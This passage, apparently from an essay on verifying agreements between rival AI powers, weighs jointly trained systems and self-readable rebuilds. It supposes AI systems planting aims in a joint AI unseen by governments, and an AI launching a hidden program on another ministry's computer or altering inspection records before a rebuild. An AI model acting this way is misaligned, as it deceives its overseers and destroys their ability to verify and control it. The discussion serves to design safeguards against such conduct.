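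Nobody can simply add together the goals of two of today's networks, so the two sides would have to train one network jointly. Both would see the data, the code and every checkpoint, so neither would need to re-run the other's training. Leskelä points out that differences between minds make it harder for them to understand each other, and with a shared system neither side would have to interpret the other's design. She suggests that people in different AI laboratories could set up a joint system to verify commitments. But the side that is ahead would have to reveal its methods, and each side could search its copy of the weights for weaknesses. Neither could use the system against the other, so both would want to keep a private one. A joint system is much better suited to running a shared power line or an early-warning centre than a navy.

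*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, includes a jointly designed AI. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that rivals would agree to build such a system or that the system would work. In the story, the two sides' AI systems design the joint one, which would be a serious weakness in a real agreement. If North's and South's opaque systems drafted the joint AI, they might give it aims that neither government holds. Each government would be watching for tricks by the other, so both could miss those aims and approve the design.

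### Systems that make themselves readable

Leskelä thinks very capable systems might rebuild themselves in a readable form to win trade, because systems that stayed opaque would lose business. The parties would then need none of these devices. So far, though, the leading systems have become less readable, as GPT-6 Astra did. Leskelä also warns that a compact design may still be hard to read, because engineers could implement the same simple principles in many ways.

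Her main objection is that the system may have changed something before the inspection. In the week before its rebuild, North's AI could start a small program on a computer in another ministry, or alter the records from which South's inspectors will judge it. The rebuilt system would contain no trace of this. Leskelä thinks that requiring agents to hide nothing relevant would be impossibly strict, since tiny differences in what they know could matter.

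The parties could ask for less by requiring each system to log every program it starts and every file it changes outside itself, and to deposit the sealed log with a neutral body long before any rebuild. The nuclear inspectors' dispute with Iran over early notice is relevant here too. An owner who announces a transparent successor on the day it is finished has already had time to prepare for the inspection, so owners would have to declare a successor when the old system starts designing it.
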